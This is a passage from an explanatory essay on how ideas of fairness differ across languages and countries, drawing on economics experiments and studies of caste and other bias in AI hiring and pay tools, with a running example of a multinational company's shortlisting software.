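Wierzbicka's own method is a reason to be less pessimistic than she is. She explains "fair" in simple words that she believes every language has. If her definition is right, a manager can explain the English concept to any colleague, though it takes a paragraph instead of a word.

Having a short word like "fair" probably does affect people's habits, because it makes a complaint easier to voice and speakers can expect others to recognise it. Wierzbicka's daughters, who grew up in Australia, used to tell her *to nie fair*, putting the English word into a Polish sentence. She writes that she found the concept alien, and hurtful within a family, but she evidently understood what they meant. She was rejecting fairness as a standard for family life, and people can disagree about where a concept applies only if they both understand it.

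The branches could avoid much of the difficulty by agreeing on a specific rule instead of the word "fair". "Nobody's score may fall because of time spent looking after a parent" is easy to translate into all the languages in the table, and the formula for equalised odds needs almost no translation. Some branches might still reject the rule or the formula, but they would understand what it meant. A perfect equivalent for "fair" would not guarantee agreement either, since David Cameron and his critics used the same word and disagreed about what it required.

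The lack of exact equivalents is harder to avoid in research. Researchers who ask people in several countries whether a decision is fair may use *gongping* in one and *haki* in another. Some of the difference between the answers could then come from the different meanings of the words.

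## How much fairness judgements differ between countries

Experiments on dividing money avoid part of the translation problem. Someone who moves three dollars from one stranger to another has judged the original division, whether or not their language has a word for "fair". Researchers still have to translate their instructions, which often include words such as "luck".

### Bargaining in small societies and sharing among children

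In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another. If the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, reports results from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Average offers ranged from about 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to about 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga hardly ever rejected a low offer, while some people in Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half.

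No society behaved as the selfish model predicts. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) notes that a society's involvement in markets and its gains from cooperation helped predict how its members played, while individual characteristics did not. But an offer is a poor measure of what someone thinks is fair, because a proposer who fears rejection has a selfish reason to be generous. In parts of Papua New Guinea, a large gift also puts the recipient in debt to the giver, which may be why people there turned down some large offers.

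Peter Blake and colleagues studied fairness without bargaining in *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (2015). They showed pairs of children aged 4 to 15 a division of sweets, and one child decided whether both would get their share or neither would. By middle childhood, children in all seven countries (Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States) were rejecting divisions that gave the other child more. Only older children in Canada, Uganda and the United States also rejected divisions that gave themselves more.

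In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (2015), Marie Schäfer, Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello studied how children share rewards for work. Pairs of children did a joint task in which one contributed more than the other, then divided the rewards. German children divided them in proportion to each child's contribution. Children from a partly hunter-gatherer group in Namibia divided them more equally and gave little weight to contribution. Children from the Samburu, a herding people in Kenya among whom older people hold authority, ignored contribution altogether. The researchers chose these communities for their contrasts, so the results are good evidence that ideas of fairness can differ a lot, but they don't show how much whole countries differ.

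### An experiment in 60 countries

The largest study of how fairness judgements differ between countries is *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden, 2025), which The Quarterly Journal of Economics published in September 2026. It added an experiment to the 2018 Gallup World Poll, which interviews representative samples of national populations. More than 65,000 people took part, with at least 1,000 in each of 60 countries.

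Each participant was a spectator, who decided what two strangers would earn and had no money at stake. The strangers were real workers who had done the same job through an online marketplace. One was due to receive 6 dollars and the other nothing, and the spectator could leave this as it was or move some of the money. The researchers assigned each spectator at random to one of three treatments:

- **Luck.** A lottery had decided who got the money.
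- **Merit.** The money had gone to the more productive worker.
- **Costly redistribution.** A lottery had decided, and for every 2 dollars the spectator took from the winner, only 1 reached the loser.

An early version of the study, *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020), sets out the options:

| Spectator's decision | Luck and merit | Costly redistribution | Inequality |
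|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | $6 and $0 | $6 and $0 | 1 |
| Move some of the money | $4.50 and $1.50 | $3.60 and $1.20 | 0.5 |
| Make the two equal | $3 and $3 | $2 and $2 | 0 |

The last column is the difference between the two payments divided by their sum. If the workers end up with *x* and *y*,

$$e = \frac{|x-y|}{x+y}$$

With only two people, this works in the same way as the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality in a country.

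*A global geography of justice*, an article about the 2025 version in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reports that spectators accepted average inequality of 0.366 when the bonus came from luck and 0.678 when it came from performance. When redistribution had a cost, the figure for luck rose only to 0.417. By these averages, merit increased accepted inequality by 0.312 and cost increased it by 0.051. The 2020 version's estimates were 0.259 and 0.050, so the effect of merit is less certain than three decimal places suggest. In both versions, merit had at least five times as large an effect as cost.

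The small effect of cost is weak evidence of how people would judge larger losses. A spectator who equalised the payments destroyed only 2 dollars of a research budget, and the same person might react differently to a tax that put an employer out of business. The low stakes are probably less of a problem for the other results, because *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) found that high stakes made no significant difference to the fairness preferences it measured.

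The researchers told spectators where the inequality came from, so a Norwegian and an Indian spectator who heard that a lottery had decided the bonus were judging the same facts. That makes a difference between their choices better evidence of a difference in values. Two branches of the company, by contrast, may choose different fairness measures because they disagree about whether applicants' records are accurate.

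### Meritocrats, egalitarians and libertarians

Almås and colleagues distinguish three views. Egalitarians accept inequality from neither luck nor performance. Meritocrats accept inequality from performance but not from luck. Libertarians accept both, as long as the procedure was fair.

Almås and colleagues also define the views mathematically. Suppose two workers, *i* and *j*, produce amounts *a*, and luck sets the price *p* that each gets for a unit. Together they earn *X*. The amounts that an egalitarian, a meritocrat and a libertarian think *i* should receive are

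$$m_E = \frac{X}{2}, \qquad m_M = \frac{a_i}{a_i+a_j}X, \qquad m_L = \frac{a_i p_i}{a_i p_i + a_j p_j}X$$

If one worker makes 30 items at 1 dollar each and the other makes 10 at 2 dollars each, they earn 30 and 20 dollars. The libertarian lets them keep what they earned. The egalitarian gives each of them 25. The meritocrat gives the first worker 37.50 and the second 12.50, which widens the gap, because the first worker made three times as many items and was paid less for each only by luck.

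In the 60-country experiment, each spectator saw only one situation, so the researchers could not tell whether any one person was a meritocrat. They estimated each country's shares of egalitarians, libertarians and meritocrats by comparing the groups that saw different situations. Suppose 25% of a country's spectators equalise the payments in the merit treatment, and 40% accept some inequality in the luck treatment. Then 25% are egalitarians and 40% are libertarians. Since 75% accept inequality from merit and 40% accept it from luck, the remaining 35% are meritocrats. This method works because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. It also assumes that hardly anyone accepts inequality from luck but rejects it from merit.

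Il Sole 24 Ore reports worldwide shares of about 50% meritocrats, 30% egalitarians and just under 20% libertarians. By this method, those shares contradict the averages in the same article. Inequality cannot exceed 1, so an average of 0.366 in the luck treatment means that at least 36.6% of spectators accepted some inequality there. If they all count as libertarians, the libertarian share must be at least 36.6%. With egalitarians at 30%, meritocrats can then be at most about a third.

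The newspaper's shares are possible only if libertarians are just the people who left a lucky winner with the full 6 dollars and everyone not otherwise classified is a meritocrat. That would count people who gave the lucky winner 4.50 dollars as meritocrats, although they accepted inequality from luck. Almås and colleagues summarise the 2025 results more cautiously. They find the meritocratic view most common in the Western world, with substantial support for the other two views in many countries.

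The three types are also a simplification, since most of Hufe and Weishaar's respondents took intermediate positions and few were strictly egalitarian or libertarian. But the types do predict people's views outside the experiments. In the United States and five European countries, Harrs and Sterba (2025, *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*) found large differences between the three types in support for taxes and benefits.

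### Which countries differ, and over what

Countries disagree much more about luck than about merit. In the 2020 results, spectators in Norway accepted the least inequality from luck, followed by those in Canada, the Netherlands, Jordan and Egypt. Spectators in China accepted the most, followed by those in Vietnam, India, Uganda and Algeria. The United States was near the middle. When performance decided the bonus, spectators in the United States accepted the fourth-highest level of inequality, behind those in Vietnam, Estonia and China, while spectators in Bangladesh, Tanzania and Malawi accepted the least.

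Performance made the most difference in Canada, Australia, Portugal and Norway, and the least in India and China. Almås and colleagues also found that richer countries had a larger share of meritocrats (a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of income per head). They cannot say why. Living under institutions that reward merit may lead people to see it as fair, or people who already see it as fair may build such institutions.

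The country results only partly support Tungodden's claim, quoted in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, that meritocracy is a Western idea rather than a global one. Egypt, Turkey and Jordan were among the ten countries where performance made the most difference, ahead of the United States, while Germany and Spain were in the lower half. Most countries had about 330 spectators per treatment, so a difference of a few places in the ranking means little, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. "Richer countries are more meritocratic on average" is a safer summary than a division between the West and everyone else.

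Averages can also obscure which views of fairness people hold. In an earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, Americans accepted much more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, and the difference arose because the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians. The gap between the countries was at least as large when performance decided the bonus as when luck did.

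Across the 60 countries, though, people disagreed more widely about luck. Much of the argument over the shortlist is also about luck, such as the bad school one applicant went to and the nephew's family connection. The branches would probably find it easier to agree that the better engineer should get the post than to agree on how far to correct for where people started.

### Do people in China think luck is fair?

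China is the hardest case to interpret. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the published study, reports that majorities in China and India opposed redistributing what people had gained by chance. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that only 35 to 40% accepted inequality from luck in China and parts of East Asia, which is hard to reconcile with a majority. In both accounts, acceptance was unusually high. Tungodden thinks living under a communist system may have contributed, but calls this speculation.

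A study of how adults treat children supports the same conclusion. Two children had done the same task but only one had received a reward, and more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to share it between them (Urban 2025, *Fair or Unfair?*). *Acceptance of inequality between children* (2025) reports that adults in Shanghai accepted twice as much inequality as those in Norway. In both places, adults accepted more inequality between older children than between younger ones. Because adults made the choices, the results are evidence about how children are brought up, not about what five-year-olds believe, although Tungodden has taken them to mean that people's views "start on day one".

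The result is surprising because China selected officials by examination for more than a thousand years. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) suggest in *Non-meritocrats or choice-reluctant meritocrats?* that many Chinese spectators were reluctant to interfere with other people's money, whatever they thought of the division. When one worker starts with all the money, a spectator who does nothing appears to favour extreme inequality.

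To test this, they asked 337 students at elite Chinese universities and 233 at elite French ones to divide 12 pieces of money between two workers. The winner started with 12 pieces and the loser with 0 for half the students, and the split started at 7 to 5 for the rest. Someone who truly wanted a very unequal result should have taken money from the loser in the 7–5 version. Each student also judged several situations besides pure luck and pure merit. The table gives the average number of pieces the loser ended up with in five of them.

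| How the winner won | French, from 12–0 | Chinese, from 12–0 | French, from 7–5 | Chinese, from 7–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 4.05 | 3.49 | 5.38 | 4.67 |
| Completed more tasks | 3.62 | 3.35 | 4.75 | 4.58 |
| Completed more tasks after tutoring | 4.62 | 3.95 | 5.50 | 5.04 |
| Completed more tasks while the loser faced an obstacle | 5.45 | 4.19 | 6.06 | 5.12 |
| Picked by software that may have been wrong | 5.05 | 4.42 | 5.82 | 5.15 |

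In the first two rows, as in the earlier finding, the French students gave the loser more after a lottery than after a contest, while the Chinese students made hardly any distinction. But the Chinese students were also about 16 percentage points more likely than the French students to keep the starting split, after Belguise and colleagues adjusted for differences in background. Very few students of either nationality wanted a 12–0 result for its own sake. After a lottery, about 3% of those who started from 7–5 chose it, compared with about 21% of those who started from 12–0. When Belguise and colleagues excluded everyone who had kept the starting split, the remaining Chinese students gave the loser significantly more after a lottery than after a contest.

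This last step is less convincing than the others. A libertarian spectator lets the result of a fair lottery stand, whether it is 12–0 or 7–5. Removing everyone who left the split alone therefore removes the libertarians, and those who remain are bound to look more meritocratic. Belguise and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining students are not a random selection, so they don't use this step to compare the two countries.

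They also argue that the Chinese students were not libertarians, because the students compensated losers whose rivals had received tutoring. But a libertarian who cares about fair procedures could also object to a rigged contest. The starting splits are better evidence, because Chinese students were about 30 points less likely to keep 12–0 than 7–5, and a strict libertarian would have had no reason to treat the two splits differently. Some students may have thought that 7–5 was about right.

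The reluctance was strongest among Chinese students from working-class and farming families, and absent among those whose families had closer ties to private business. Belguise and colleagues suggest that the reluctant students felt redistribution was not an ordinary person's decision. That is plausible in a country where people have little say in policy, though the link with family background is only a correlation. All the students were at elite universities, and the experiment did not cover India, where merit had made as little difference as in China.

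An experiment in a single country shows how much the wording of a choice can matter. For *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game* (2023), Telle and Tjøtta, economists at the University of Bergen, recruited 206 American spectators online. Two workers had each turned down a guaranteed 140 points for an even chance of 400 points or nothing, and one of them had won. In one version, spectators typed the number of points to move from the winner to the loser, which could be zero. In the other, they first ticked either "I want to redistribute" or "I do not want to redistribute", and typed a number only if they chose to redistribute.

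Spectators could produce the same outcomes in both versions, but the share who moved nothing rose from 12.3% to 38.0%, and average inequality rose from 0.42 to 0.56. The increase in inequality is nearly three times the worldwide effect of making redistribution costly, and close to half the effect of merit. When Telle and Tjøtta asked people for their reasons, one said it wasn't their right to interfere, which could reflect either reluctance or a principle.

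The 60-country study also offered an explicit option to leave the money alone. It offered this option in every country, so the wording cannot by itself explain why China differs from Norway. The wording could explain part of the difference if people in some countries are more inclined to choose such an option, as Belguise and colleagues found among their students.

Chinese views look less unusual in surveys that ask for opinions without having people redistribute money. *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) describes a comparison of China, the United States and Germany in the Journal of Economic Inequality. People in China considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck, a view closer to that of Americans than Germans. They also supported government redistribution about as strongly as Germans did, and far more than Americans. An earlier survey, reported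 in Science Norway's *Chinese are more right wing than Americans*, found that most people in all three countries thought it unfair to get ahead by pure luck, although more people accepted it in China than in the other two.

These findings fit together fairly well if many people in China think that correcting for luck is the government's job, not theirs. In Belguise and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese students agreed at least as strongly as the French ones that the state should reduce income gaps. Views of luck itself probably still differ. *Not My Money to Touch* (2023) notes that during China's move to a market economy, many opportunities to get rich depended more on luck than on merit. Belguise and colleagues describe a survey experiment in which reading about people who got rich through lucky opportunities made Chinese citizens less willing to redistribute. People who have watched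 their neighbours prosper in this way may see luck as a chance open to everyone. Tungodden adds that some cultures have no concept of pure luck, because they believe that everything happens for a reason.

So the 60-country study is strong evidence of what people in China do as spectators, but much weaker evidence that they think luck is fair. The company could easily misread its managers in a similar way. If it shows them the software's shortlist and asks whether they want to change anything, a branch whose managers dislike overruling others will seem to approve of the list. The company would learn more by asking managers to rank some applicants before they see the scores.

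### Disagreement inside each country

By some measures, most of the world's disagreement about fair division is between people in the same country. In *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, Bechert and Osberg (2026) used a 2019 survey that asked 51,582 people in 34 countries what people in various jobs should earn. They divided each person's figure for the chairman of a large national company by their figure for an unskilled factory worker. Differences within countries accounted for 95.1% of the variation in these ratios.

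In the average country, the median respondent thought the chairman should earn about five times as much as the worker. Bechert and Osberg conclude that most people almost everywhere are fairly egalitarian about pay at the top, and that countries differ mainly in how far an inegalitarian minority departs from this view. The most inegalitarian fifth of respondents accounted for 86.3% of the variation within countries.

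That also shows a limit of the calculation, which gives great weight to extreme answers. A few people who would pay the chairman hundreds of times as much as the worker can outweigh everything else, including real differences between countries. Another limit is that the survey asked about the two ends of the pay scale, and people may disagree in other ways about the pay of two engineers.

Differences between countries can matter even when most of the variation is within them, as a simpler example shows. Suppose 20% of people in one country and 70% in another would let a lucky winner keep the whole bonus, and the two countries have equal populations. If each person counts as 1 for letting the winner keep it and 0 for not, the variance within the countries averages 0.185 and the total variance is 0.2475, so about three quarters of the variation is within countries. But two people drawn from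 different countries would disagree 62% of the time, compared with 42% for two people from the second country and 32% for two from the first. Nationality would predict any one person's view poorly, but it would still help predict how a country would vote.

Social characteristics explain little of the disagreement within countries. In the 2020 version of the 60-country study, Almås and colleagues compared people by sex, age, education, income, employment and family situation. In the pooled results, none of these shifted the inequality a spectator accepted by more than about 0.015. Effects that run in opposite directions in different countries could cancel out when pooled, so single-country studies can find differences that the pooled results miss. Among 15-year-olds in Norway, for example, those from families with low income and little education were more likely to divide earnings equally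 between a more and a less productive worker.

People's views of fairness can also change with age and experience. Most Norwegian children are egalitarian in the fifth grade, but from the seventh grade onwards the meritocratic view is the most common. *Attitudes to inequality* describes an American trial that randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds to preschool, a programme for their parents or neither. More than two years after the programme ended, the children who had gone to preschool were more egalitarian than those who had received neither. There was also some evidence that doing better at school made young women in Kenya more meritocratic. If schooling can change people's views within a country, some of the differences between countries may come from their schools rather than from long-standing moral traditions.

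### What these experiments leave out

The workers in the 60-country experiment were anonymous strangers who had done the same task and would never meet the spectator. That makes the results easy to compare, but it leaves out most of what the Confucian or ubuntu thinkers would want to know. No spectator had to choose between a nephew and a stranger, or between a senior colleague and a junior one. As far as the spectators knew, neither worker was in greater need or belonged to a group that the other's ancestors had wronged.

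Some evidence suggests that such relationships change what people do. Almås and colleagues describe experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone in which people with greater exposure to war divided money more equally with members of their own group, but not with outsiders. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), the published version of the survey about treating strangers and those close to us, adds that people trusted a wider range of others in countries where they distinguished less between the two. How much they distinguished also varied with their society's economic, political and religious organisation. Two branches that make the same choices about anonymous workers could therefore make opposite choices about the nephew.

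Researchers have studied the effect of status less. The Samburu children, who live in a society that gives authority to age, ignored how much each child had contributed. But the experiment compared whole communities and did not vary the rank of the children who shared the reward, so it did not test whether status influenced them. The company could run a better test by changing one detail of an application at a time. Managers in every branch could judge the same engineer as a stranger, as a colleague's relative, or as someone ten years older than the rest of the team.

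A spectator who feels torn can split the bonus into 4.50 and 1.50, but the company cannot split a job between two applicants. In hiring, people also argue about what counts as merit, whereas the experimenters had already settled this by telling spectators which worker had produced more.

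## Whether fairness measures for AI carry over from one country to another

Suppose a company has tested its hiring system in the United States and found that it shortlists qualified women as often as qualified men, and qualified black applicants as often as white ones. It now wants to run the same test in India. The test might cover the wrong groups, it might rely on records that misrepresent people, or people in India might prefer a different measure of fairness. A longer list of groups and better data could solve the first two problems. Only the third would suggest that people in the two countries have different ideas of fairness.

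Researchers developed many of these tests with Western data. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) examined 416 papers published between 2018 and 2022 at FAccT, the leading conference on AI fairness. They could identify where the participants or the people in the datasets came from in 128 papers. Of those 128, 84% used only people from Western countries, and 63% used only Americans. The count is now dated, but companies still use measures from those years.

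### Which groups to protect

*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) looked at what happens when these methods are used in India. The researchers, who worked at Google, interviewed 36 academics, activists, lawyers and other experts with 10 to 30 years' experience working with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice. They also studied Indian policies, news reports and AI systems already in use. Expert interviews are a good way to find problems, but they don't show how common those problems are or what most Indians consider fair.

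Besides gender, the interviewees worried about caste, religion, class, disability and ethnicity. Dalits, whom other Hindus treated as untouchable, make up about 17% of the population, and Muslims about 14%.

Even if the company added caste to its list, it would have to infer each applicant's caste from other details, because few applications state it. The details that work in one country may not work in another. American postcodes often indicate race because of past segregation, but many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. Indian surnames often reveal caste or religion, but in 2021 researchers had no large dataset of Indian names to test with, whereas American researchers could use census data. The same detail can also mean different things within India. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but its owner in a village would be "the richest in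 town".

### People the data miss or misdescribe

At the time of the study, about half of India's population had no internet access. Most of them were women, people in rural areas or Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples. A system that learns from online records will therefore have the most data on middle-class men. The standard measures can't detect this if the missing people never apply. If the company advertises only online, it could shortlist 80% of the qualified applicants in every group and still get no applications from most of the qualified women in a district.

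Other records describe the wrong person. Fairness measures assume that each row of data belongs to one individual, but many Indian women share or borrow phones. In household surveys, men often answer for women, and the surveyor records the answers as the women's. One interviewee had studied women who expected lenders' software to be biased against them, so they took out loans in male relatives' names. The women repaid the loans, but the men got the better credit records. A lender that tested its software against those records could find equal error rates for men and women while still underrating the women.

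### Quotas as a different idea of fairness

Nearly all the interviewees brought up reservations, the quotas that India's constitution allows for disadvantaged groups. India introduced them for Dalits and Adivasis and later extended them to other groups. Sambasivan and colleagues describe reservations as a way to repair centuries of subordination, and contrast them with equal opportunity and equalised odds, which they trace to American law and thought.

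A quota can conflict with those measures even when every recruit is qualified. Suppose an employer reserves 15 of 100 posts for Dalits:

| | Dalit applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 900 |
| Qualified | 20 | 300 |
| Hired under the quota | 15 | 85 |
| Share of the qualified hired | 75% | 28% |

An auditor testing for equal opportunity would report a large bias against the other applicants. To pass the test, the employer would have to hire about 6 Dalits and 94 others. But a supporter of the quota would say that the 15 posts are fair because so few Dalits had the chance to become qualified or to apply. Better data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about which measure to use.

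Many Indians oppose reservations, though, and many Western countries have used quotas for women in politics or on company boards, so the disagreement isn't simply between India and the West.

Sambasivan and colleagues also argue that adapting a model to India can be "window dressing" if nothing else changes. One of their examples is a facial recognition service that police used in eight Indian states. Its developers adapted a Western model by retraining it on photographs of Indian film stars. Because these stars are mostly fair-skinned and able-bodied, the retraining replaced the model's foreign bias with a local one.

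That example shows only that developers can adapt a model badly. The stronger argument concerns what happens after a mistake. Interviewees said that AI systems had replaced the local officials who used to help poor people with problems, so when a central server stopped someone's welfare payments, nobody knew whom to ask. Journalists and researchers had little access to the data, whereas in the United States outsiders with such access had helped bring about bans on facial recognition. If this is right, the Indian branch needs a working appeals process as well as a test for caste bias.

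### Newer evidence on caste bias

Indian employers discriminated by caste long before they used AI. *Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem* (Nirmender, 2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell sent matching applications to more than 500 Indian companies. Applicants with Dalit surnames got interviews at about two thirds the rate of those with upper-caste surnames.

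The evidence on language models is less clear. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four models score résumés for 14 jobs in India. They made 80 versions of each résumé with different names, some with surnames common among the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (the legal categories that cover most Dalits and Adivasis). The type of surname had no significant overall effect on scores or shortlisting. *Invisible Filters* (2025) tested names that signalled caste, gender or region in transcripts of Indian job interviews, and also found no significant effect. But Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often.

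Scores for the same résumé could still differ a lot depending on the name. One model gave a résumé 55 out of 100 under the name "Pooja Nadar", whose surname the researchers had placed in the protected group, and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". A different model gave another résumé 78 under "Sneha Yadav", also from the protected group, and 55 under "Sneha Jha". These gaps violate individual fairness, since two applicants with the same record should get similar treatment. They are not evidence of caste bias, because Roy and colleagues picked out the pairs afterwards, and some large gaps will arise by chance among so many comparisons.

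Nirmender's essay suggests why tests of this kind may miss much of the problem. Hiding surnames, like deleting sex from the data, leaves other clues. A system trained on past hiring can still pick up caste from an applicant's address, school, father's occupation or gaps in employment. Roy and colleagues changed only the name, so their test could not detect this. Nirmender offers no new measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, and it gives the Indian branch another reason to examine how its system treats career gaps.

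Models may react more strongly when people state their identity outright. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, asked nine models for advice on pay and prices on behalf of Indian technology workers. The 39,150 prompts used 87 descriptions of the person's identity, including 24 for caste. For each pair of prompts that differed only in identity, the researchers compared the two amounts the model suggested, *S*<sub>a</sub> and *S*<sub>b</sub>:

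$$\Delta = \frac{|S_a - S_b|}{(S_a + S_b)/2} \times 100$$

Suggested salaries differed by 20.2% on average, about the gap between 900,000 and 1,100,000 rupees. That figure also covers differences by religion, region, gender, disability and town or village residence, so it does not measure caste bias alone. Whether someone lived in a town or a village made the most difference in most models.

The formula also ignores which person gets the higher figure, so a model whose answers vary erratically with small changes in wording will score badly even if it favours no group. Sarvam 105B, developed in India, had the largest average difference (37.9%), but the groups it favoured changed a lot from prompt to prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average difference of only 12% but was the most consistent about which groups it favoured. The Sarvam result is also a reason not to assume that a locally built model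 will treat local groups more evenly.

Caste matters in matchmaking as well as in hiring and pay. *Sima AIunty* (2026), an audit of AI matchmaking, points out that a model may absorb the caste hierarchy through assumptions about what is normal, without using caste labels.

### Which measure people choose in four countries

To find out whether people in different countries prefer different measures, Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States. Participants chose between demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and a simpler rule that the researchers call quantitative parity. It requires the same number of people from each group, however many applied:

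$$|\{\hat{Y}=1,\ G=A\}| = |\{\hat{Y}=1,\ G=B\}|$$

The vertical bars mean "the number of". With two groups, quantitative parity is in effect a quota of half the places for each. If 200 men and 50 women apply for 50 jobs, quantitative parity gives 25 jobs to each sex, so half the women and one in eight of the men succeed. Demographic parity gives 40 jobs to men and 10 to women, so one in five of each group succeeds.

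Participants considered three situations. In one, a sales company was hiring, and far more men than women had applied. In another, a teacher was giving awards for art projects to pupils, some of whom had artist parents who might have helped. In the third, a manager was choosing which men and women would receive an employee award. After each, participants chose the measure they would adopt or said they would use a different rule.

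Before this, they took an eight-question test on the measures. The main results cover only the 1,532 of the 4,000 who got at least five answers right.

| | Passed the test, out of 1,000 | Main pattern of choices | Made the same choice in all three situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 512 | Varied with the situation | 39.5% |
| France | 240 | Quantitative parity more often than elsewhere | 34.6% |
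| Japan | 496 | Mostly equal opportunity | 40.1% |
| United States | 284 | Mostly equal opportunity | 30.3% |

Country made more difference than gender or religion. But the results did not fit a division between East and West, since Japan resembled the United States more than it resembled China, and France and the United States differed. No measure had majority support in any country.

Sasaki and colleagues conclude that no single measure can apply globally, but their results suggest a weaker conclusion. When participants rated each measure separately, people in all four countries accepted most of them, although those in China, Japan and the United States were slightly less happy with quantitative parity. So people in two countries could have different favourites and still both accept equal opportunity, which is all an overlapping consensus would require.

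The French preference is also uncertain. People who did worse on the test were more likely to choose quantitative parity, and France had the lowest pass rate. The researchers excluded everyone who failed, but someone could pass while misunderstanding one measure completely.

The questionnaire may have added to the confusion. The published English version explains demographic parity with the text meant for quantitative parity, so a careful reader could have got the test questions about demographic parity wrong. If participants saw the same text, the test excluded some people for answering according to the explanation they were given.

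Education may also explain some of the difference between countries. Graduates often chose equal opportunity, while people with less schooling were more likely to choose quantitative parity. About 69% of the Chinese sample had a degree, compared with 42% in France, 30% in the United States and 27% in Japan.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the French choices reflect universalism, the republican idea that all citizens are equal members of the state. But a universalist could equally object to counting men and women separately. A simpler possibility is that French people are used to equal numbers, because French law has required parties to field as many women as men in many elections since 2000. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

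### Republicans and Democrats

People in one country can disagree just as sharply. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,975 Americans to choose between two algorithms for lending, insurance or healthcare. One ignored characteristics such as sex and race and was more accurate overall, but it made more mistakes about a disadvantaged group than about others. The other reduced that gap but was less accurate overall. Each person made 12 choices, and the researchers randomly varied the size of the gap, the loss of accuracy and other details.

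The probability of choosing the algorithm that reduced the gap was 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. In a follow-up with 594 people that gave numbers of applicants instead of abstract percentages, the figures for Democrats and Republicans barely changed. An average for the United States would therefore describe neither party well. These results cannot be compared directly with those of Sasaki and colleagues, because the situations and options were different.

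Members of both parties, however, were less willing to reduce the gap when doing so meant losing more accuracy. Participants overall chose the algorithm that reduced the gap 65% of the time when it was 5 percentage points less accurate than the other, and 39% of the time when it was 20 points less accurate. At 20 points even Democrats preferred the more accurate algorithm, and at 5 points Republicans were evenly divided. Much of the disagreement was about how much accuracy to give up, rather than whether unequal errors matter at all.

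People also disagree about which groups deserve help. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,193 people for *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*. Liberals and conservatives both approved of an algorithm that treated everyone equally and condemned one that favoured historically privileged groups. But when a hiring algorithm favoured historically marginalised groups, liberals rated it as highly as the one that treated everyone equally, while conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favoured privileged groups.

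Lima and colleagues found that participants disagreed about who, if anyone, was marginalised. Telling them about past injustice did not change their views of the algorithm. An Indian branch that asked its managers which groups to protect might find that they disagree too.

### Do fairness tests impose Western ideals?

Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* that testers currently check whether AI systems match Western ideals and then present the result as universal progress. They say testers use Western demographic categories, Western definitions of harm and mostly Western data, and often treat the majority group's results as the standard for everyone else. They want the affected communities to help design the tests. Their position paper has no new data, but the studies of India and of FAccT support much of what it says about groups and data.

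The argument is weaker when it comes to the measures themselves. A test for equal opportunity can be written as

$$|TPR_A - TPR_B| \le t$$

where *TPR* is the share of qualified people whom the system shortlists and *t* is the largest gap the test allows. Nothing in the formula makes A and B racial groups, and neither group is the standard for the other. An Indian branch could compare Dalits with other applicants and an American one could compare black and white applicants, each with its own limit. The test by Nair and colleagues works in much this way. It applies a general formula to Indian groups and flags differences above 10%, a threshold they do not claim is universal.

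Countries can share a fairness measure and set its groups and thresholds locally, which is a good reply to the claim that the formulas are inherently Western. But if one country allows a gap of 2 points between groups and another allows 40, they are applying very different standards with the same formula. A government or a company's head office could also leave out the group that suffers most when it chooses which groups to compare. Countries, or a company's branches in them, would need to agree on a maximum gap and on who may ask for a group to be added.

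The company must also know which group each applicant belongs to. Sasaki and colleagues did not ask their French participants about ethnicity, because they understood French law to forbid it. In India, recording caste to test for bias could expose applicants to more bias. A branch that cannot collect the data safely or legally cannot run the test, even if everyone accepts the measure.

Barcomb and colleagues also point out that some communities may not want an AI system to judge them at all. Local thresholds and better tests do not address that objection. The company could let applicants ask for a human decision instead, although the human might be more biased than the software.

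Local settings can work even when applicants from several countries compete for one post. The company can check for caste bias among the Indian applicants and racial bias among the American ones. If the branches allow different gaps between men and women, the company can satisfy both by applying the stricter limit. But if one branch requires a quota and another requires equal opportunity, there may be no shortlist that satisfies both, as in the example of the 100 posts.

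## What governments have agreed, and how their laws apply it

A company cannot settle all of this between its branches, because each branch has to obey national hiring laws. Most of those countries' governments have also promised fair AI by endorsing international texts. The texts closely resemble each other, but the laws would treat the same shortlist quite differently.

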